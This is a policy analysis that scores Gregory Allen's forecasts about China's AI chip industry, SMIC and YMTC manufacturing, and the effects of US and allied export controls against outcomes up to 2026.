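Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in an interview that the company had about 95 percent of the market before the export controls (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). After years of losses, Cambricon made a profit of about 1 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, on revenue more than 40 times that of a year earlier.

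Allen's forecast about specialized chips has also come true in China. According to IDC figures reported by 劉 (2026) in *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強*, specialized AI chips outsold GPUs in the country for the first time, by 1.016 million to 991,000. Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon supplied 95 percent of the specialized chips.

Other counts put the Chinese companies further ahead. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, gave them more than half the market in July. In October, 界面新闻's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达，中国芯片自主化是必然之路* (2026) reported Huawei executive Eric Xu's claim that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China. IDC's numbers for the first half of the year don't support Xu's claim, though Huawei could have passed Nvidia since. IDC's count may also leave out some Nvidia chips. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026),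 IDC did not say whether it included the advanced B200 and B300.

Unit counts also overstate the Chinese suppliers' position because they don't account for differences in chip speed. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's Ascend 910C had about a third of the computing speed of Nvidia's B200. Huawei compensates by using more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips and is about 1.7 times as fast as an Nvidia system with 72, but it uses nearly four times as much electricity. That may be reasonable in a country with plenty of power, provided its factories can make enough chips. Huawei plans to release two successors, the 960DT and the 960PR, in the first and third quarters of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

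The claim that older nodes would be enough has proved less accurate. Google's comparison did not really support it, because Google's chip and the Nvidia GPU it was tested against were both made at 28 nm. The test showed that a specialized design could beat a general one on the same node. Nvidia then added specialized AI circuits to its GPUs, and Google moved its later TPUs to newer nodes. Huawei's AI chips use 7 nm technology, which was the most advanced in the world when Allen wrote.

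The AI chip claim is partly borne out. Chinese companies have a far larger share of their home market in AI chips than China's position in chips generally would suggest, but their products are slower than Nvidia's, and Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models. Chinese customers also did not choose freely between Nvidia and domestic suppliers, because the US government limits what Nvidia can sell and the Chinese government requires companies to get approval to buy it.

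### The bubble and the champions

Allen warned that a financial bubble "could slow" China's AI sector. He had heard this from Chinese investors, and he noted that a few companies with very high valuations and little profit had taken most of the money. Because he said only that this could happen, the warning cannot be scored as right or wrong, but something close to it happened. In 2017, Chinese companies attracted 48 percent of the world's equity investment in AI startups, and American companies attracted 38 percent. In 2023, private AI investment was $67.2 billion in the United States and $7.8 billion in China, according to Stanford's AI Index. SenseTime went public in December 2021 and lost almost half its value in one day the following June, when early investors became free to sell. Beijing's crackdown on technology companies and US sanctions also drove investors away, so a bursting bubble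 was at most part of the cause.

SenseTime was one of five companies the Chinese government had named as its "AI Champions", along with Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek. Allen described them as companies the state was allowing "to dominate" the technology in return for help with national security. Of the five, only Alibaba is clearly among today's leaders in both models and chips. Baidu and Tencent are still large AI companies, but SenseTime and iFlytek have fallen behind in general-purpose models. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the best-known Chinese developers of such models, were founded in 2023. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, already existed but was not on the list. Allen was reporting the government's choices and did not predict that these companies would stay ahead, but he gave SenseTime more attention than its later importance justified.

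### The gap between Chinese and American models

The Tsinghua report concluded in 2018 that China was in a race of "two giants" with the United States, and Allen agreed that China was among the leaders. He also wrote that where China was behind, current trends suggested the gap would narrow.

The American lead in language models grew at first. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and Chinese companies had nothing as good at the time. Then they caught up quickly. According to Stanford's AI Index, at the end of 2023 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 17.5 percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and by 31.6 points on HumanEval, a programming test. A year later the leads were 0.3 and 3.7 points. These figures exaggerate the convergence, because both countries' models were close to the maximum score and the tests could no longer distinguish well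 between them.

A better measure is how long Chinese models take to match an American model's performance. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that this lag had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind. The comparison covers only released models, so the true gap is larger if American companies are holding back stronger systems than Chinese companies are.

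Allen's forecast of a narrowing gap has held since 2023, though not for the first part of the period. The lag of months in AI is also much shorter than SMIC's five-year lag in advanced manufacturing. Western researchers gave Allen one reason for this difference in 2018, when they told him that other laboratories quickly replicate AI breakthroughs. Chipmakers find it much harder to replicate advances because they also need machines that only a few companies can build.

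## Claims about what the export controls would do, checked against outcomes

The October 2022 controls targeted AI chips, the software for designing them, the chipmaking machines that only a few companies can build, and the components of chipmaking equipment. In a CSIS paper published four days after the rules, Allen explained why the government had restricted all four at once.

The government had disclosed the restrictions on AI chips a month earlier, and critics thought they would backfire. Chinese designers had struggled because Chinese customers preferred Nvidia's chips, and the critics argued that if Nvidia could no longer sell its best chips there, the designers would get the revenue they needed to catch up. Allen agreed with this reasoning but thought the other three restrictions addressed the problem. To stop Chinese companies from designing substitutes, the rules restricted chip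 design software, a market led by three mostly American companies, and barred factories anywhere from making high-end AI chips for Chinese designers.

That left an "all-Chinese" route of designing the chip in China with pirated software and having a Chinese factory make it with older technology. Allen called this route complicated, expensive and risky, and wrote that the government had moved to "stomp out that approach as well" by restricting chipmaking equipment. If China then tried to build its own equipment, it would have to build it without American components.

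### What the government wanted

The evidence mostly supports Allen's statement that the government was "strangling with an intent to kill". The rules denied SMIC's 14 nm factory even the older equipment that other Chinese factories could still buy. In *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* (CSIS, December 2024), Allen recalled that Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export controls, had claimed the rules would shut down China's advanced production.

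Leaving chips below either performance limit legal looked like restraint but was partly a mistake. It let Nvidia slow the data exchange on its A100 chip and keep selling it in China as the A800. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from March 2025, officials had expected the controls to leave Chinese customers with a chip from 2017. They did not know that Nvidia could alter a finished chip by blowing tiny fuses, which it had built in to work around manufacturing defects. The statement of intent holds for AI chips and the factories that could make them.

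Allen had missed the loophole too. His 2022 paper presented the two-part limit as a way to exempt chips for products such as video game consoles.

### The near-term forecasts

Cambricon was added to the Entity List on December 15, 2022, ten weeks after the rules came out. Two other designers, Biren and Moore Threads, followed in October 2023. But Allen had forecast that every other Chinese designer "of any significance" would also be added in "the near future", and three years later Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin were still not on the list. Together they supplied 11 percent of the AI chips shipped to Chinese data centers in the first half of 2026. Even if "the near future" is read as three years, the forecast was only partly correct.

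Allen also wrote that advanced factories at SMIC and YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory, "may be forced to slow or halt production" without American parts and support. He presented this as a possibility, and only YMTC came close to it. The U.S. government put YMTC on the Entity List the same day as Cambricon, on much stricter terms than SMIC faced. Allen's October 2023 CSIS paper, *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, reported that YMTC had abandoned plans for a 232-layer memory chip, "perhaps only temporarily". That month the research firm TechInsights found 232-layer YMTC chips in a consumer storage drive, and in early 2025 it found a newer chip with about 270 layers. Industry estimates put YMTC's capacity at about 130,000 wafers a month in 2024, and the company was still expanding.

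SMIC kept advancing. On August 29, 2023, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro phone. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon had designed its main chip, and SMIC had made it at 7 nm. CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip* relied on TechInsights for the chip's origin, so this finding does not depend on Allen's unnamed industry sources. Huawei had taken the route Allen described in 2022, and industry officials told him that Huawei had probably used pirated American design software. But SMIC still needed foreign machines, and the phone's memory chips came from the South Korean company SK Hynix.

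Allen underestimated SMIC partly because of a factual mistake. In his 2022 paper, he wrote that the company had reached mass production at 14 nm only that year. In 2023, he wrote that it had offered 14 nm chips since 2019 and had been selling 7 nm chips since at least July 2022, three months before he wrote the earlier paper. Factories can sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of their 14 nm equipment at 7 nm, so SMIC already owned nearly all the equipment it needed to make 7 nm chips.

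He also forecast that other Chinese companies and factories were unlikely to join SMIC and YMTC in advanced production "anytime soon", which has been partly borne out. The forecast held for processors for at least two years. According to his March 2025 report, SMIC's Shanghai site still had the only active 7 nm line in China. It did not hold for memory, because in January 2025 TechInsights identified a 16 nm chip from CXMT, a maker of working memory, although the 2022 rules were meant to stop Chinese production at 18 nm and below.

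Allen made his boldest claim in November 2022 in a Time article, *The Only Way the U.S. Can Win the Tech War with China*. He wrote that the immediate consequences of the export controls were "essentially guaranteed to be disastrous for China" and called the loss of American equipment and support "the equivalent of a technological death sentence" for the most advanced factories. Nvidia had announced its A800 chip more than a week earlier. Over the following year, the company's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion, though not all of that was for AI chips. YMTC had a bad year, but the forecast was not borne out, because China's AI companies could still buy chips close to the best available and the country's leading chipmaker was still advancing.

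### Controls without allies

A warning in the same article has held up better. The United States had acted alone, and Allen wrote that if China persuaded American allies to develop substitutes for US equipment, the long-term results "could be disastrous" for the United States. He cited Britain's 1946 sale of 25 jet engines to the Soviet Union as a precedent. Soviet engineers copied the engine and used the copy in the MiG-15, a fighter that shot down American aircraft over Korea.

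The warning cannot be scored, because it was only about what could happen and the allies did eventually act. Japan's rules took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch rules in September, with some deliveries allowed until January 2024. The delay gave China time to buy chipmaking equipment. Its imports rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, according to a Financial Times analysis that Allen cited. Some of these purchases probably replaced American machines, and others were stockpiling before a widely expected deadline.

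Sales of chipmaking equipment to China stayed high after the allies joined the controls. The industry association SEMI put them at about $50 billion in 2024, or 42 percent of the world total. Allen's figure for 2021 was $29.6 billion, or 29 percent. In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from November 2024, he argued that the rules had changed what China bought more than how much it bought. It bought fewer advanced machines and more of the still-legal machines for making older chips.

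American companies also found ways around rules that applied only to exports from US soil. In 2016 the three largest US equipment makers' sales to China were about 1.1 times the value of such equipment shipped there from the United States. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1, because they were shipping more from other countries. Allen and Goldston found in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025) that allies often lacked an equivalent of the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule, which would leave their companies similar ways around controls.

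### How Allen revised his account

In October 2023 Allen conceded that the controls had so far failed to push SMIC back. He called this "not especially surprising", although a year earlier he had described the same rules as a devastating blow. He blamed the allies' delay, Chinese stockpiling and badly written rules. A 2020 restriction on SMIC, for instance, barred equipment "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below, but almost every machine that can make those chips can also make less advanced ones.

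Allen, who had overestimated the effect of the controls in 2022, underestimated it in 2023 when he forecast that SMIC would "likely soon" have the capacity to make 35,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. Seventeen months later, his sources put output at 20,000. SMIC had enough lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers, for 85,000 wafers a month across its 14 nm and 7 nm lines, but it was short of the American machines that etch, coat and inspect wafers.

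By December 2024 he was arguing that the controls had kept SMIC from producing on a large scale. This claim was better supported, but he overstated it. He wrote that SMIC had once expected to make "hundreds of thousands" of 7 nm wafers a month, which is hard to reconcile with the planned 35,000 he had reported in 2023.

| Published | Forecast | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SMIC would soon have capacity for 35,000 7 nm wafers a month | About 20,000 produced in early 2025 | Not borne out |
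| November 2024 | No US policy change would persuade China to give up replacing American chip technology | China kept pushing domestic chips after Washington loosened its rules in 2026 | Borne out |
| December 2024 | The controls' greatest potential effects were still ahead | No date or measure given | Cannot be scored |
| March 2025 | Huawei and SMIC would most likely stay at 7 nm, or a flawed 5 nm, for many years | SMIC had a process between the two in December 2025 | Not yet due |
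| March 2025 | China would have millions of Huawei's Ascend chips within a year or two | Nearly 900,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in the first halves of 2025 and 2026 combined | Not yet due |

The forecast of millions of Ascend chips depends heavily on what share of SMIC's chips work. Allen's sources said SMIC was aiming for 50,000 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2025. This reported forecast cannot be scored because SMIC does not publish the figure. At about 80 Ascend 910B chips per wafer, 50,000 wafers would produce 4 million chips, but only 20 percent of them worked, leaving 800,000. Huawei joins two of these to make one Ascend 910C, and about a quarter of the pairs fail during assembly, so SMIC's output would be enough for 300,000 910Cs a month if it made nothing else. Huawei's actual AI chip shipments to Chinese data centers averaged about 95,000 a month in the first half of 2026. As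 Allen pointed out, SMIC also has to make phone chips, so the gap does not prove that SMIC missed its target.

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines would greatly help SMIC get well past 7 nm. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and China has never been able to import them. In his December 2025 testimony, Allen told senators that SMIC had been stuck at 7 nm for years and might remain there for years more. Days later, TechInsights reported that Huawei's newest phone chip used an improved SMIC process, denser than its 7 nm process but well short of other companies' 5 nm. SMIC therefore entered 2026 with something close to the "flawed 5 nm" Allen had allowed for in March. Also in December, Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine. It had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for one.

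### DeepSeek as evidence

When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many commentators took it as proof that the controls had failed. Allen thought it showed that the first version of the controls had failed. DeepSeek said it had trained V3, the model underneath R1, on Nvidia's H800, another chip modified to fit the 2022 limits. The H800 was legal to sell in China until the U.S. government closed the loophole in October 2023. Former officials told Allen that the administration had understood the problem by December 2022.

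DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million hours of chip time, which at $2 an hour comes to about $5.6 million. That covers only the final training run, not earlier experiments or the chips needed to serve users, so the low figure doesn't show that chips had stopped mattering.

Angela Zhang, a law professor, argued that the restrictions had pushed DeepSeek to become more efficient. Allen replied that every AI company already had a strong financial reason to save computing power. He is probably right about efficiency in general, but he accepted that the H800's slow connections had steered DeepSeek toward particular techniques. US companies could copy those techniques and run them on far more chips, because DeepSeek had published them.

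### Would China have built the first million-chip cluster?

Allen claimed that without the controls, China would perhaps have built the first million-chip cluster. This cannot be scored, but some of its assumptions can be checked. His evidence that the controls caused a shortage is good. He quoted DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Wang Qi, a vice president at Tencent's cloud business. In May 2025, Wang called limited chips and computing resources "the most severe problem". Liang also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power for the same results.

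But a shortage does not show that Chinese companies would have outspent American ones. At the prices Allen gave the Senate, a million leading chips would cost $25 billion to $60 billion. In February 2025 Alibaba announced about $53 billion for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Allen expected five American companies to spend more than $450 billion on AI in 2026 alone. Chinese companies might have planned to spend more if they could have bought the best chips. Allen noted that their data center spending had been close to American levels before the controls. It seems fair to call it "possible" that Chinese companies would have outspent American ones, but calling it "likely" is harder to defend.

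Allen made a stronger argument in March 2025. Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so any it sold to China would have left fewer for its other customers, most of them American. The controls therefore increased the American supply, regardless of who would have built the largest cluster without them.

Critics reply that the controls also strengthened Chinese competitors. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* says they "turbocharged" China's efforts to stop using American equipment. *Backfire* (2025), from the US technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that Huawei became more innovative under pressure. ITIF estimated American companies' lost sales to Huawei at $33 billion from 2021 to 2024, while Huawei's share of the world telecom equipment market rose from 32 percent in 2018 to 34 percent in 2024. Those market shares are weak evidence about AI chips.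 Allen himself supplied better evidence for the critics. He reported that from 2019, when no significant US controls applied to YMTC, the company and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full time to remove American technology because they feared future controls.

Allen replied that China wanted self-reliance anyway. A 2015 government roadmap had already called for Chinese companies to supply 30 percent of the equipment for 20 to 14 nm chips by 2025, and to build EUV machines by 2030. China also came to dominate solar cells and became a leader in electric cars without US export controls. Tesla helped China's electric car industry by training local suppliers and workers, many of whom later served its Chinese competitors. Allen concluded that chip controls had "both helped and hindered" Chinese companies. The controls made Chinese leaders more determined to replace American technology,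 but made foreign parts and expertise harder to get.

The solar and car examples show that China can succeed without export controls to provoke it, but they do not rule out that controls sped up its chip industry, and Allen cautioned against reading too much into them. His data on equipment makers are more relevant. Research spending at eight large Chinese companies grew quickly both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. In 2023, Chinese companies still supplied only 9.6 percent of the chipmaking equipment sold in China, or 15 percent by another estimate. Newer evidence gives more support to critics who say the controls sped up China's progress. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers, which would have been impractical a few years earlier.

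### Smuggling and changes in sales policy

China was never completely cut off from banned chips, which makes the effect of the controls harder to isolate. Buyers had little reason to smuggle chips while the A800 and H800 were legal, but smuggling grew after October 2023. The news site The Information spoke to people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Some smugglers fooled inspectors by copying the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines. Researchers at CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000, enough for a large cluster but far fewer than a million chips.

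Huawei's use of shell companies may have mattered more. Government officials told Allen that TSMC had unknowingly or carelessly made more than 2 million Ascend 910B chips for companies acting for Huawei. After assembly losses, that is enough for about 750,000 Ascend 910Cs.

TSMC says it has not knowingly supplied Huawei since September 2020, and it alerted the US government in 2024 after TechInsights found a TSMC chip in a Huawei product.

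US policy on legal sales also kept changing. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, and in July it reversed the decision. On December 8, six days after Allen testified, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review.

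Beijing then held back purchases of the H200 and pressed companies to use domestic chips. Allen's counterfactual would look more plausible if Chinese companies had bought every H200 they could get. Chinese demand for American chips evidently depends on the Chinese government as well as on US rules. This may have been true even without the controls, since Beijing had told government agencies in 2019 to replace foreign technology within three years. But by 2026 Chinese leaders had also seen the United States cut off ZTE, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC, so their caution about the H200 is weak evidence of what China would have bought otherwise.
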